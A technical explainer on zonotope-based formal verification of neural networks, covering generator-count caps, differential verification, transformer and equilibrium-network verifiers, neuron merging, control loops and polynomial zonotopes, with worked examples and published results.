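In a digit classifier with 784 inputs and six hidden layers of 200 sigmoid neurons, the list grows from 784 generators to 1,984 without a cap. With a cap of 800 and Girard's method, a typical layer receives 800 generators and adds 200. The method keeps 600 of these and boxes the other 400. Half of the boxed generators are new errors, which lie along the axes, so boxing them doesn't enlarge the set. The other half are slanted, so each layer boxes about a quarter of the slanted generators it received. If the method chose them at random, about 24% of the original 784 would be left after five reductions. The actual loss is smaller than this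 suggests, because the method keeps the generators with the highest scores.

With a cap of 1,600, the verifier would reduce the set only once, after the fifth layer, and would box 184 of 1,584 slanted generators. But this cap would save little time. The five linear layers between hidden layers need about 277 million multiplications without a cap, 269 million with a cap of 1,600, and 160 million with a cap of 800.

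### Equivalence checking without a cap

*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2025) describes VeryDiff, a tool that checks whether two networks behave alike, the second typically being a pruned copy of the first. VeryDiff's published algorithm alternates linear and ReLU steps and has no reduction step. If a proof fails, the tool splits the input set in half and tries each half separately. Splitting also indirectly limits the list of generators, since a smaller input set tends to make fewer neurons unstable, but the verifier has to repeat the linear and ReLU steps for each half.

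VeryDiff propagates one zonotope for each network and a third, the differential zonotope, for the difference between their values. If x and y are the values entering a linear layer in the two networks, the difference after the layer is

W_1 x − W_2 y = W_1 (x − y) + (W_1 − W_2) y,

apart from the biases. The first term carries the existing difference forward, and the second adds the effect of the changed weights. Both terms are small if the networks are similar, even when x and y have wide ranges.

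The differential zonotope helps most at unstable neurons. Suppose that matching neurons in the two networks both have bounds −1 and 3, and that their inputs differ by at most 0.1. The usual ReLU enclosure gives each neuron its own error generator of length 0.375. Subtracting one enclosure from the other bounds the output difference by 0.825, of which 0.75 comes from the two error generators. But a ReLU never increases the difference between two inputs, so the true difference is at most 0.1. VeryDiff's enclosure of the difference gives exactly this bound, using one new generator of length 0.05.

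This precision requires more factors. Each pair of matching neurons may add three factors across the three zonotopes, one for each network's ReLU error and one for the error in the difference. Two ACAS Xu networks could need 5 + 3·300 = 905 factors, compared with 305 for a single network. The differential zonotope needs no factor of its own if both neurons are stable or one is inactive.

Teuber and colleagues also describe generator compression. Before the first layer, VeryDiff deletes the generator of any input that cannot vary. In some of their tests on handwritten digits, only 15 to 24 of the 784 pixels vary, so VeryDiff starts with at most 24 generators instead of 784. The deleted columns contain only zeros, so deleting them adds no reduction error. The step has no effect when every pixel may change, and it does not limit the generators that the ReLU layers add later.

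A longer preprint of the paper, *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024), contains an ablation that compares VeryDiff with and without the differential zonotope. The table gives the number of proofs completed within two minutes each. A speedup below 1 means the differential zonotope made the tool slower on problems that both versions solved.

| Property and networks | Proofs with it | Proofs without it | Median speedup |
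|---|---|---|---|
| Similar outputs, ACAS Xu | 150 | 149 | 0.8 |
| Similar outputs, pruned digit classifiers | 352 | 23 | 0.9 |
| Similar outputs, pruned and retrained digit classifiers | 484 | 106 | 5.1 |
| Same class, pruned digit classifiers | 885 | 895 | 0.8 |
| Same class, pruned and retrained digit classifiers | 1,401 | 1,433 | 0.8 |

On the digit classifiers, the differential zonotope is very useful for proving that the two networks' outputs differ by at most a fixed amount. It does not help prove that both networks choose the same class. If the first network's two highest scores can be almost equal, even a tiny difference between the networks can change which class scores highest. Computing the differential zonotope then only takes time away from splitting the input set.

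The result changes if the property covers only inputs that the first network classifies with high confidence. A confidence of at least 90% requires the highest score to exceed every other by at least ln 9 ≈ 2.2, so a small difference between the networks can no longer change the class. On networks for classifying particle collisions, the version with the differential zonotope completed 77 such proofs, compared with 73 for the version without it.

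Both versions in the ablation use generator compression, so the table does not measure its effect. The comparison with α,β-CROWN, a leading general verifier, does not isolate that effect either, because VeryDiff's median speedup of 324.5× on the particle networks reflects the whole system.

Adding a cap to VeryDiff would be harder than adding one to an ordinary verifier. Athavale and colleagues explain that the three zonotopes must share their generator columns; otherwise, the bound on the difference is no tighter than a plain subtraction. Boxing each zonotope separately would still be sound, but the new boxes would not share factors. The verifier could instead stack the three zonotopes and reduce them as one set. For a layer of n neurons, this set has 3n coordinates, so a full box would need up to 3n generators instead of n.

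Athavale and colleagues built their 2026 tool, TwoSafe, on VeryDiff's propagation. TwoSafe compares two runs of one network on slightly different inputs, to prove robustness over a whole input region instead of around one image. Both runs use the same weights, so the second term in the formula above disappears. TwoSafe handled networks with six layers of 50 ReLU neurons and others with a layer of 500, whereas the previous method was limited to 15 ReLU neurons. This comparison, too, is between whole systems.

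### Why transformers add generators faster

A transformer processes a sequence of vectors, one for each word or word fragment (token). Its attention layers combine information from different tokens. Linear maps first turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer outputs the weighted sum of the values.

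Scores and weighted sums both involve multiplying two uncertain quantities. A zonotope can't represent such a product exactly. For example, let

x = 1 + 0.5β_1 + 0.2β_2 and y = 2 + 0.5β_1 − 0.2β_2.

Multiplying out gives

xy = 2 + 1.5β_1 + 0.2β_2 + (0.25β_1² − 0.04β_2²).

The first three terms fit into a zonotope. The bracket contains squares of the factors, so the verifier has to replace it with an interval. The squares lie between 0 and 1, so the bracket lies between −0.04 and 0.25. The verifier therefore shifts the centre by 0.105 and adds a new generator of length 0.145.

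A faster but looser method multiplies the radii of x and y. Both radii are 0.7, so the bracket lies between −0.49 and 0.49, and the new generator has length 0.49. It is looser because it ignores the cancellation between the two β_1β_2 terms.

The tighter method processes every pair of generators, so its running time grows with the square of their number. Halving the number of generators cuts this work to a quarter but only halves the work in a linear layer, so a cap can save more time in attention layers than in feed-forward networks.

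But boxing the set just before a product loses a lot of precision. If the verifier boxed both generators in the example, x and y would vary independently, with the same radii of 0.7, and the bounds on xy would widen from [0.26, 3.95] to [−0.59, 4.59].

Softmax adds further generators because it contains exponentials and a division. A verifier can write the weight for score s_i among n scores as

1 / (e^(s_1 − s_i) + … + e^(s_n − s_i)).

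This form uses only differences between scores, so shared factors can cancel before the verifier encloses the exponentials. Enclosing each exponential adds an error generator, and so does enclosing the reciprocal. These errors affect only the weight being computed, so their generators are parallel and the verifier can merge them without loss.

The table shows the number of new generators for one block of a small transformer. The transformer has 32 tokens, 128 entries per token, and 4 attention heads, which are separate copies of the attention mechanism that split the entries between them. The block also has a layer of 128 ReLU neurons per token. The numbers are calculated from these sizes, assuming that the verifier adds one generator for each complete dot product or weighted sum.

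| Step | New generators |
|---|---|
| Scores, 4 · 32 · 32 | 4,096 |
| Softmax weights, after merging parallel generators | 4,096 |
| Weighted sums of values, 32 · 128 | 4,096 |
| ReLU neurons, 32 · 128 | up to 4,096 |

Each block can add up to 16,384 generators. If only one token's vector may change, the input has 128. Without the merging step, softmax alone would add 131,072 generators instead of 4,096. Even with merging, twelve such blocks could produce about 197,000 generators in 4,096 dimensions, taking up 3.2 GB in single precision. Normalisation layers that divide by a standard deviation would add more generators.

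A cap has to be well above 4,096 here to preserve any relations after a full boxing step, because a box needs a generator for each coordinate. The verifier also has to reduce the set at the right place, because residual connections in transformers add a layer's input to its output. If the verifier reduces the set inside the layer, the copy that bypasses the layer still contains the old factors. Adding that copy to the layer's output then brings the removed factors back, and the new box no longer shares factors with the copy. The verifier can avoid both problems by reducing the set before the two paths separate or after they join.

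Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) applied zonotopes to transformers with a system called DeepT, described in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*. They introduced the multi-norm zonotope, which can represent perturbations with a limit on their total size as well as those with a separate limit on each entry. For example, the squares of a group of factors can be constrained to add up to at most 1. If a neuron has coefficients 3 and 4 for two such factors, they contribute a radius of √(3² + 4²) = 5, whereas two ordinary factors would contribute 3 + 4 = 7.

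When reducing the set, a verifier could soundly treat the factors in such a group as ordinary ones, but it would lose the tighter radius. It can instead keep the whole group and reduce only the ordinary generators that the layers add. In the small transformer above, the group would have at most 128 factors for one token, so keeping them all would add little overhead.

DeepT certified robustness for perturbations that were on average 28 times as large as those the best earlier method could handle. It also proved that replacing any words in a long text with synonyms would not change the classification. Checking every combination would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long. Both results are for the complete system, including the new set representation and the enclosures for softmax and dot products, so they do not show how much limiting the number of generators contributes to precision or speed.

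### Capping the list during training

Set-based training passes sets through the network as its weights are updated, so that the trained network produces smaller output sets. Koller and colleagues proved a time bound for their method that allows for a generator from every neuron in every layer, so the bound does not depend on capping the number of generators.

Training needs more memory than verification because a training program usually keeps each layer's generators until it has computed the gradients, while a verifier can discard them once it has computed the next layer's. In the sigmoid network with six layers of 200 neurons, the generator matrices entering the last six linear layers contain about 1.8 million numbers, or 7.1 MB per image. A cap of 800 generators would reduce this to about 4 MB if the program skips the last reduction, saving about 310 MB for a batch of 100 images.

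The reduction does not have to be sound during training, because the loss is not a proof. The program could delete the shortest generators instead of enclosing them in a box. This would avoid the error that the box adds and the need to keep at least one generator per neuron. A verifier would still have to check the trained network with a sound method.

Either kind of reduction can make training less smooth, because a small change in the weights may change which generators the program keeps and make the output radius jump. Deleting generators also leaves part of the set out of the loss, so training may fail to shrink that part. Training the same network with different caps would show how much these effects matter.

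### Merging neurons before they add generators

Ladner and Althoff shrink the network instead of the zonotope. Their method removes neurons whose outputs barely vary over the input set and adds an interval to the next layer to cover the removed variation. A removed neuron needs no activation enclosure, so it adds no error generator of its own.

The method sorts neurons into buckets. Each bucket has a value y and a tolerance δ, and contains the neurons whose output bounds lie entirely between y − δ and y + δ. Let B be the neurons in a bucket, I_B their output bounds, and W_B the columns of the next weight matrix that multiply them. The method deletes these neurons and replaces the next layer's bias b with

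b ⊕ W_B I_B.

The second term contains every contribution the deleted neurons could make, so a proof for the smaller network also holds for the original. If c_B and r_B are the centres and radii of the intervals, the term has centre W_B c_B and radius |W_B| r_B.

Suppose two sigmoid neurons have output bounds of 0.98 to 1.00 and 0.97 to 0.99, and a neuron in the next layer multiplies them by 2 and −1.5. Together they contribute between 0.475 and 0.545. The method deletes both neurons, adds 0.51 to the next neuron's bias, and covers the remaining variation with an interval of radius 0.035. If the two neurons always rose and fell together, their changes would partly cancel and their true contribution would vary by only 0.005 in each direction, but merging loses this cancellation, as boxing does.

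The error term depends only on the widths of the neurons' intervals and the weights that multiply them, not on the value y. A neuron with narrow bounds could therefore be removed on its own with the same error, although the method uses a bucket only if it contains several neurons. If all neurons in a layer are merged, the method passes a box to the next layer.

The error interval can add back some generators, because a zonotope represents it with one generator for each neuron left in the next layer. These generators lie along the axes, so the verifier can merge them with the errors that the next activation step adds. In the six-layer sigmoid network, if about 67 of the 200 neurons remained in each hidden layer, the final list would have about 1,186 generators instead of 1,984. If the verifier did not merge parallel generators, the error intervals in the hidden layers could add another 335.

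Bounds on the neurons' outputs determine which ones to merge. Computing these bounds with the full zonotope would waste the time that merging is meant to save, so the method passes only the zonotope's interval hull, a box, through the next linear and activation layers. The verifier then merges neurons and passes the full zonotope through the smaller layers.

Ladner and Althoff call these look-ahead bounds tight. They are the best bounds for the box, but the zonotope's own bounds can be much narrower. In the earlier five-generator example, x − y has a radius of 3.8 over the zonotope and 8.8 over its interval hull. The look-ahead may therefore miss neurons that could be merged and make the error interval wider than necessary.

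The method sets the tolerance δ automatically by searching for the value that leaves a given share of the neurons, starting with a very small share. If the proof fails, it keeps more neurons and tries again, until it reaches the original network. A poor first choice therefore adds time but does not prevent a proof that the original network would allow.

### How much merging saves

The buckets can be static or dynamic. Static buckets sit at the values where an activation function levels off, which are 0 and 1 for sigmoid and 0 for ReLU. Dynamic buckets can sit at the centre of any neuron's output range.

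The table gives results with static buckets on two digit classifiers, each with six layers of 200 neurons. The perturbation ε is the allowed change per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The "proved" columns give the images proved robust as a share of those that the original network allowed.

| ε | δ | Sigmoid neurons left | Sigmoid proved | ReLU neurons left | ReLU proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
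| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 58.8% | 100% | 28.8% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 33.4% | 100% | 29.3% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 13.2% | 98% | 31.4% | 92% |
| 0.005 | 0.0001 | 63.8% | 100% | 56.2% | 100% |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 42.4% | 100% | 55.7% | 100% |
| 0.005 | 0.1 | 23.9% | 69% | 55.0% | 76% |

A larger tolerance removes many more neurons from the sigmoid network but makes little difference for the ReLU network, where most of the merged neurons are inactive and can be removed even with a tolerance of zero. At ε = 0.001, the largest tolerance leaves slightly more ReLU neurons than the smallest. Ladner and Althoff explain that heavy merging in early layers loosens the bounds in later layers, so fewer neurons there can be merged.

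Removing an inactive ReLU neuron saves only a row of the generator matrix, while removing a sigmoid neuron also saves the column for its error. Most of the saving in the ReLU network therefore comes from having fewer rows, not fewer generators.

Merging active ReLU neurons seems riskier. In Ladner and Althoff's *Specification-Driven Neural Network Reduction for Scalable Formal Verification*, a shorter paper on the same method, the ReLU network kept only 4% of its proofs at ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.1, compared with 92% in the table. That paper mostly uses dynamic buckets, which also merge active neurons. This may explain much of the gap, although the two versions differ in other ways.

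Convolutional networks need dynamic buckets because neighbouring pixels often have similar values that are not near 0 or 1. In a set of networks that classify small colour photographs, the automatic version kept about 10% of the neurons on average. The method also ran on a network with up to 32,768 neurons per layer, the width used in the earlier memory calculation, where boxing a short list could not help.

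Merging can also start with the input image. For a convolutional sigmoid network, this reduced the input from 784 pixels to an average of 28, so the zonotope started with far fewer generators. The average time fell from 4.59 seconds for the original network to 0.78 seconds. This speedup reflects both smaller layers and fewer generators.

Running time generally fell roughly in proportion to the number of neurons. The experiments compare each reduced network with the original, not with a zonotope verifier that uses order reduction, so they do not show whether merging or a cap gives tighter bounds in the same amount of time. A verifier could also use both. Merging narrows the layers, which lowers the number of generators that a box needs.

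Aggressive merging can make the bounds useless. Ladner and Althoff cite another method that reduced ACAS Xu networks to 10 neurons in total but produced output sets with radii of up to 10^17. Their own method kept 61% of the neurons in an ACAS Xu test and reduced the verification time from 7.38 to 4.21 seconds. The verifier split the input set many times but merged the neurons only once, because a reduced network remains sound for every subset of the input set used to construct it.

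## Reduction when a network is applied repeatedly

A feed-forward network has a fixed number of layers, so the list of generators has a maximum length even without a cap. There is no such limit when a program runs the same network or layer repeatedly. For example, a neural controller may choose a new action every tenth of a second for as long as a vehicle is moving. An equilibrium network repeats one layer until its values stop changing, and the number of passes depends on the input.

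Each pass through the network adds generators to the set. In one benchmark discussed below, a controller with 300 hidden neurons acts 20 times while the verifier follows the system through 20,000 short time steps. Without reduction, the controller alone could add 6,000 generators to a four-dimensional set, and the nonlinear dynamics would add more at each time step.

Applying a network repeatedly also feeds the error from each reduction back into the same calculation. The error shrinks over later passes if each pass shrinks the set, and grows if each pass stretches it.

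### Networks that compute a fixed point

An equilibrium network has one hidden layer, which receives its own output as an input. For an input x, the hidden values z* satisfy

z* = ReLU(Wz* + Ux + b),

and a linear layer turns z* into the scores. A point that the layer maps to itself, such as z*, is called a fixed point. Some equilibrium networks have no fixed point for a given input, or several. Monotone equilibrium networks, or monDEQs, restrict W in a way that guarantees exactly one.

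Simply repeating the layer may diverge even if a fixed point exists. Programs therefore use a damped step, for example

z_(n+1) = ReLU((1 − α)z_n + α(Wz_n + Ux + b)),

which converges if α is small enough. This method is called forward-backward splitting. An alternative, Peaceman–Rachford splitting, converges for every positive α but has to carry a second vector of auxiliary values.

*Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* includes an example with two hidden neurons. With α = 0.1, one step computes

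z_1 ← ReLU(0.5z_1 − 0.1z_2 + 0.1x_1 + 0.1x_2),
z_2 ← ReLU(0.1z_1 + 0.5z_2 − 0.1x_1 + 0.1x_2).

For the input (0.2, 0.5), the values converge to about (0.123, 0.085). The network outputs class 1 if z_1 is greater than z_2, as it is here. The verifier has to prove that the class stays the same when each input changes by up to 0.05.

### When a set contains all the fixed points

Suppose one step takes every point of a set S, with every allowed input, to a point of S. Then a run that starts in S never leaves it. The run converges to the fixed point for its input, so if S includes its boundary, that fixed point is also in S. The verifier can therefore stop as soon as a new set lies inside the one it came from, without knowing how many steps a real run would take.

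In the example, let S be a square with half-width r around (0.123, 0.085). Both neurons stay active near this point, so the step is linear. It maps the square to a set with half-width

0.5r + 0.1r + 0.1 · 0.05 + 0.1 · 0.05 = 0.6r + 0.01

in each coordinate. This set fits into the square if r is at least 0.025.

With r = 0.025, the square contains every fixed point but doesn't prove the property. The difference z_1 − z_2 has a centre of about 0.038 and a radius of 0.05, so it could be negative. The set after one step is smaller and also contains the fixed points. It has the generators

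(0.0125, 0.0025), (−0.0025, 0.0125), (0.005, −0.005), (0.005, 0.005),

and the radius of z_1 − z_2 is 0.035, which is enough for the proof. Another step reduces the radius to 0.028. Over the exact set of fixed points, it is 0.023.

These later sets need not be nested. A step maps each fixed point to itself, so a sound enclosure of the step keeps every fixed point of the current set in the next one. The usual loop analysis is less precise because it collects the values from all passes into one set, including intermediate values that a finished run never returns, and in this example it fails to prove the property.

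A starting set can be too tight. A square with half-width 0.02 also contains all the fixed points, but one step maps it to a set with half-width 0.022. The new set doesn't fit inside the original square, so the comparison is inconclusive. Craft, the verifier built on this method, therefore enlarges its set slightly at each reduction until it finds containment.

The argument also requires the step to cover every combination of an allowed input and a point of S. If S shared factors with the input set, the calculation would leave out some combinations. A reduction that replaces all the generators avoids this problem by giving S new factors, although losing shared factors usually makes bounds worse.

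### A set that is easy to compare

Checking exactly whether one zonotope lies inside another is co-NP-complete, so an efficient exact method probably does not exist. Craft uses a set representation, the CH-Zonotope, that makes an approximate check fast. For p hidden values, it consists of all points

a + Aν + diag(b)η,

where the entries of ν and η lie between −1 and 1. The matrix A contains generators, and b contains the half-widths of a separate box. A CH-Zonotope is called proper if A is square and invertible. It then has p generators in A and p more in the box, but the check only needs the inverse of A.

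A ReLU step adds its errors to b. The next linear map turns the box into ordinary generators, so A gains p columns and is no longer square. Craft restores a proper set by error consolidation, which uses the change-of-basis rule from the earlier section on new axes to enclose the generators in a PCA box. The new generators are the principal directions, each multiplied by its coefficient. (The paper's displayed formula reverses the factors, which would scale the rows of the basis matrix, but its text and proof scale the columns.) Consolidation leaves the box b unchanged. If A does not span the whole space, Craft adds directions to complete the basis.

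To check whether a later set with centre a′, generators A′ and box b′ lies inside a proper one, the verifier computes

d = max(0, |a′ − a| + b′ − b)

entry by entry. This is the part of the shift and of the new box that the old box doesn't cover. The new set lies inside the old one if every entry of

|A⁻¹A′| **1** + |A⁻¹ diag(d)| **1**

is at most 1. Here **1** is a vector of ones, which adds up each row. The first term measures the new generators in units of the old ones, and the second does the same for the uncovered part of the box. With k columns in A′, the check takes O(p²(p + k)) time.

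The check is sound but incomplete. Suppose the old set is a square with half-width 2, and A and b each contribute 1 to the half-width. A square with half-width 1.5 and the same centre lies inside it. If the smaller square is stored only as generators, the first term is 1.5 and the check fails, because it can't use the spare room in the old box to cover generators. The check succeeds if the smaller square is stored as a box.

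In practice, Craft's check seems to lose little precision. In the Craft experiments on sets with 40 dimensions, it was on average 1.8% less precise than the linear program of Sadraddini and Tedrake and more than 10,000 times as fast. The linear program took over 500 seconds per check on average, and proving a single property can require hundreds of checks.

Craft reduces (consolidates) the set only every third or fifth step, updates the principal directions every 30 steps, and compares the current set with the ten most recent consolidated ones. The containment argument still applies because several consecutive steps can count as one larger step.

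### What Craft proved

The table covers the first 100 test images of each dataset. The "not broken" column counts the images that the network classified correctly even under a strong attack. This count is an upper limit on the number of images that any verifier could prove robust.

| Network | Hidden values | Change per pixel | Not broken | Proved | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 40 | 0.05 | 70 | 36 | 17.2 s |
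| Digits, fully connected | 87 | 0.05 | 75 | 30 | 15.8 s |
| Digits, fully connected | 200 | 0.05 | 80 | 26 | 14.0 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 648 | 0.05 | 80 | 68 | 22.4 s |
| Colour photographs, fully connected | 200 | 0.008 | 36 | 22 | 16.8 s |
| Colour photographs, convolutional | 800 | 0.008 | 32 | 29 | 41.1 s |

For every image, Craft found a set that contained the fixed points, so the missing proofs come from loose bounds rather than failed containment checks. The gap is large for the fully connected digit networks and small for the convolutional ones.

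The best earlier method used semidefinite programming and could not handle more than 87 hidden values. On the network with 40 hidden values, it verified 18 images at a change of 0.05, taking 196 seconds per image. For smaller changes, the earlier method and Craft differed mainly in speed. At 0.01 on the network with 87 hidden values, the earlier method verified 98 images in 1,388 seconds each, and Craft verified 99 in 1.4 seconds each.

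An ablation on the network with 87 hidden values shows which parts of Craft matter.

| Version | Fixed points enclosed | Proved | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 100 | 30 | 17.5 s |
| Box only, no generators in A | 100 | 0 | 0.4 s |
| Generators only, no box b | 100 | 30 | 23.2 s |
| No deliberate enlargement | 50 | 9 | 18.9 s |
| Final set must lie inside its predecessor | 100 | 0 | 7.1 s |

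Using the box alone is fast but yields no proofs, and with forward-backward splitting it also diverges quickly. Removing the separate box loses no proofs here, but Craft then finds containment only for a much narrower range of α. The last row confirms that the extra steps after containment help, because they tighten the bounds without having to produce nested sets.

The experiments isolated the effect of reduction by repeating Craft's exact steps with ordinary, unreduced zonotopes. The unreduced zonotopes gave practically identical bounds for the properties Craft had failed to prove, and would not have proved any of them. On the network with 40 hidden values, reduction made the calculation almost five times as fast.

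Reduction adds little lasting error here because the solver keeps shrinking the set. In the two-neuron example, each step multiplies distances by about 0.51, so about 0.1% of a reduction error is left after ten steps. Craft also stops reducing once it has found containment, so further solver steps shrink the errors that remain. In separate tests with two to four hidden values, each consolidation increased the volume of the set, and five solver steps roughly cancelled the increase.

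This benefit is not guaranteed. The exact solver always converges, but its enclosure may still grow because it includes abstraction errors.

### Controllers in a feedback loop

A neural controller takes the state of a physical system, such as a car's position and speed, and outputs a control input, such as a steering angle. The system's dynamics then determine the next state from the current state and the control input. A verifier has to pass a set of states through both the network and the dynamics at every time step.

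The state and the control input depend on each other, since the controller computed one from the other. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes*, by Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri (2023), gives an example with the dynamics

x_next = sin(x) − u + 0.1w,

where u is the control input and w is a disturbance between −1 and 1. The state starts between 0 and 1, so x = 0.5 + 0.5β_1. Linear enclosures of the controller and the sine give

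u = 0.1 + 0.2β_1 − 0.1β_2,
sin(x) = 0.45 + 0.42β_1 + 0.03β_4,

and therefore

x_next = 0.35 + 0.22β_1 + 0.1β_2 + 0.03β_4 + 0.1β_5.

The radius falls from 0.5 to 0.45 because the controller pushes harder when the state is larger, which cancels almost half of the coefficient of β_1. If the verifier instead treats u as an unrelated interval, the radii add up to 0.45 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.85. The set then seems to grow even though the controller is shrinking it, and the error carries over into the next step.

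Verifiers often lose the link between the state and the control input because they use separate tools for the network and the dynamics, and these tools exchange only output bounds. Order reduction can also lose this link if it replaces the state's factors after the controller runs but before the dynamics are applied. As with the residual connections in a transformer, the verifier can avoid this by reducing the state before it runs the controller, or by reducing the state and the control input together.

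### Wrapping over many time steps

Even preserving the link perfectly does not prevent the wrapping effect. Suppose the dynamics rotate the state about the origin, and the verifier replaces the set with its interval hull after each step. The exact set returns to its starting position after a full circle. If the computed set starts as a square, eight turns of 45 degrees make it 16 times as wide, since each turn multiplies the width by √2. The factor is about 200 for 36 turns of 10 degrees and about 480 for 360 turns of 1 degree.

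Shorter time steps usually make a simulation more accurate, but here they increase the error because the verifier reduces the set more often. A higher cap weakens the effect. The verifier can also reduce only when the list exceeds the cap, instead of after every step. Krsmanović and colleagues illustrate the effect with repeated reduction to order 1 and conclude that it makes sense to measure the error from a reduction over time as well as right after it.

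### Symbolic zonotopes

A symbolic zonotope stores an identifier with each column of its generator matrix to record which factor the column belongs to. An ordinary generator matrix does not keep this record once the verifier handles the state and the control input as separate sets. When the verifier adds two symbolic zonotopes, it adds the columns with matching identifiers and places the others side by side. Shared factors can therefore cancel even between sets stored separately.

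Trapiello and colleagues use a reduction that limits a set to q factors. It keeps the most important factors and their identifiers, so these still match the same factors in other sets. It replaces the rest with new factors, which do not yet match any in other sets.

This matters when the controller acts less often than the verifier updates the state. The same control input then enters several time steps. In a small example of theirs, a control input u stays constant over two steps:

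x(1) = −x(0) + u, x(2) = −x(1) + u.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives x(2) = x(0). With x(0) = β_1 and u = β_2, the β_2 terms cancel in the symbolic calculation, which returns the range −1 to 1. If the verifier reduces x(1) = −β_1 + β_2 to the single term 2β_3, the range of x(1) does not change. However, β_2 no longer cancels in the second step, so the computed range of x(2) becomes −3 to 3, three times as wide as without the reduction.

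Trapiello and colleagues tested the method on versions of five standard control problems, with q = 200 throughout. The benchmark with 20,000 time steps took 1.5 seconds on a laptop. For almost all the problems, the method either proved safety or showed a clear violation without splitting the initial set. It could do neither for a double pendulum with a wider range of starting states, because the accumulated error became too large. Since q was not varied, the results don't show how sensitive the bounds are to this cap.

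The verifier solved the double pendulum problem in 5.1 seconds, using 19 splits of the initial set. For each split, it chooses the initial factor whose generator grew the most in length between the start and the end. The reduction has to keep all the initial factors, even if their generators become short, because otherwise the verifier could not trace the final set back to them.

### How much of the growth comes from reduction

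Reduction may not be the cause when an enclosure diverges, because abstraction errors also return at every step. Fingerhut and colleagues tried to separate the two causes by changing the cap. Each of their networks predicts the next state of a physical system from the current state, rather than controlling the system, and the verifier feeds the resulting zonotope back into the network.

In the main experiment, the networks predict the levels of two connected tanks with a constant inflow. After every time step, the verifier uses Girard's method to reduce the set to order 20, or 40 generators for the two levels. With three-layer networks, all the enclosures stayed finite. They were 1.3 times as large as a sampled estimate of the true set at first and 4.3 times as large after 33 steps.

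With eight-layer networks, the median size exceeded 10^6 after 11 steps and reached 2.9 × 10^37 after 30, while the sampled set shrank by a factor of more than 10,000. The size stayed below 10 in 19 of 60 runs.

Fingerhut and colleagues then repeated the test on eight-layer networks for the tanks and for a pendulum, with orders of 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200. Raising the order from 20 to 200 made the enclosure about ten times smaller after 20 steps, and almost all of this gain came by order 100. The median time at which the enclosure exceeded 100 times the size of the sampled set did not change for either system.

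A factor of ten is large for a verifier whose bounds are nearly tight enough, but small compared with this divergence. Between steps 11 and 30 of the main experiment, the median size grew by a factor of up to about 45 per step. At that rate, an enclosure ten times smaller reaches any given size less than one step later. This may be why the higher order did not delay the divergence.

Most of the growth therefore probably comes from abstraction errors, which build up from one time step to the next as they do from layer to layer. The three-layer results support this explanation, because those runs used the same reduction and stayed finite. But the sweep tested only Girard's method and did not include a run without reduction, so it does not show exactly how much each cause contributed.

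Reduction could matter more in a real control loop. The tank experiment had a constant inflow, so there was no dependence between state and control for a reduction to remove. In the sine example, removing that dependence nearly doubled the radius in a single step. A similar sweep on a neural controller, with the reduction at different points in the loop, would show how often this happens in practice.

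## Reducing polynomial zonotopes

Much of the abstraction error in a zonotope verifier comes from enclosing bent or curved activation functions between two parallel lines. A parabola can follow the graph more closely. For a ReLU neuron whose input lies between −1 and 1, the best line leaves an error generator of length 0.25. Kochdumper and colleagues use the parabola (x + 1)²/4 here, which leaves an error generator of length 0.125. But an ordinary zonotope cannot represent squared factors, so the verifier needs a more general set, and the number of generators then grows much faster.

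### Generators with exponents

A polynomial zonotope is the set of all points

c + m_1 g_1 + … + m_h g_h + β_1 d_1 + … + β_q d_q.

Each m_i is a monomial, a product of powers of the factors α_1, …, α_p, such as α_1³α_2. An exponent matrix records these powers. All the factors α_k and β_j lie between −1 and 1. The vectors g_i are called dependent generators because several of them can share a factor. The vectors d_j are the independent generators, and each has its own factor β_j.

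For example, let α multiply the generator (1, 0) and α² multiply the generator (0, 1), with the centre at the origin. The set is the parabola y = x² between x = −1 and x = 1. It contains (−1, 1) and (1, 1) but not the point (0, 1) halfway between them, so it is not convex. Any ordinary zonotope that contains the first two points also contains the third.

*Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper and Althoff, 2019) presents a format that stores only the monomials that occur in a set. An earlier format reserved a generator for every combination of factors up to a fixed degree. With 20 factors and degree 10, that is 30,045,015 generators, even if the set uses only one.

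Linear layers are still exact because they change the generators but not the exponents. Bounds are harder to compute because finding the exact range of a polynomial takes too long to do for every neuron. Verifiers therefore first enclose the set in an ordinary zonotope by replacing each monomial with a new factor of its own. A monomial with only even exponents lies between 0 and 1, so the verifier can shift the centre by half the monomial's generator and then halve that generator. For the parabola, this gives the box with x from −1 to 1 and y from 0 to 1.

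### How squaring multiplies the generators

Suppose a ReLU neuron has the input x = α. With the parabola above, its output is

0.125 + 0.5α + 0.25α² + 0.125β,

where β covers the approximation error. One generator has become three. If the next layer applies a parabola to this expression, it produces the monomials α to α⁴, which a polynomial zonotope represents exactly. It also produces β, αβ, α²β and β². To save time, Kochdumper and colleagues replace each of these products with a new independent factor, which loses its relation to α and β.

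In general, a quadratic step keeps the h dependent generators and adds one for every square and every product of two of them:

h becomes h + h(h + 1)/2.

The q independent generators also multiply with the dependent ones and with each other:

q becomes q + hq + q(q + 1)/2,

plus one new error generator for each neuron that the parabola does not match exactly. The table applies these formulas to a network with two inputs and layers of 50 neurons, assuming that every neuron adds an error.

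| After layer | Dependent | Dependent, equal monomials merged | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| 2 | 20 | 14 | 1,625 |
| 3 | 230 | 44 | 1,355,300 |

The verifier can merge generators that have the same monomial by adding them, which doesn't change the set. For example, the square of α_1α_2 and the product of α_1² and α_2² are both α_1²α_2². Two factors have only 14 different monomials of degree 1 to 4, so merging reduces 20 generators to 14. But merging barely helps with the independent generators. Even with merging after every layer, the third layer has 1,345,550 of them, and a fourth would have about 900 billion.

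The verifier produces far fewer generators by reducing the set before squaring it. If it cuts the 1,625 independent generators to 50 before the third layer, that layer produces 2,075 instead of 1.3 million. Reducing the set after the third layer would require building all 1.3 million first.

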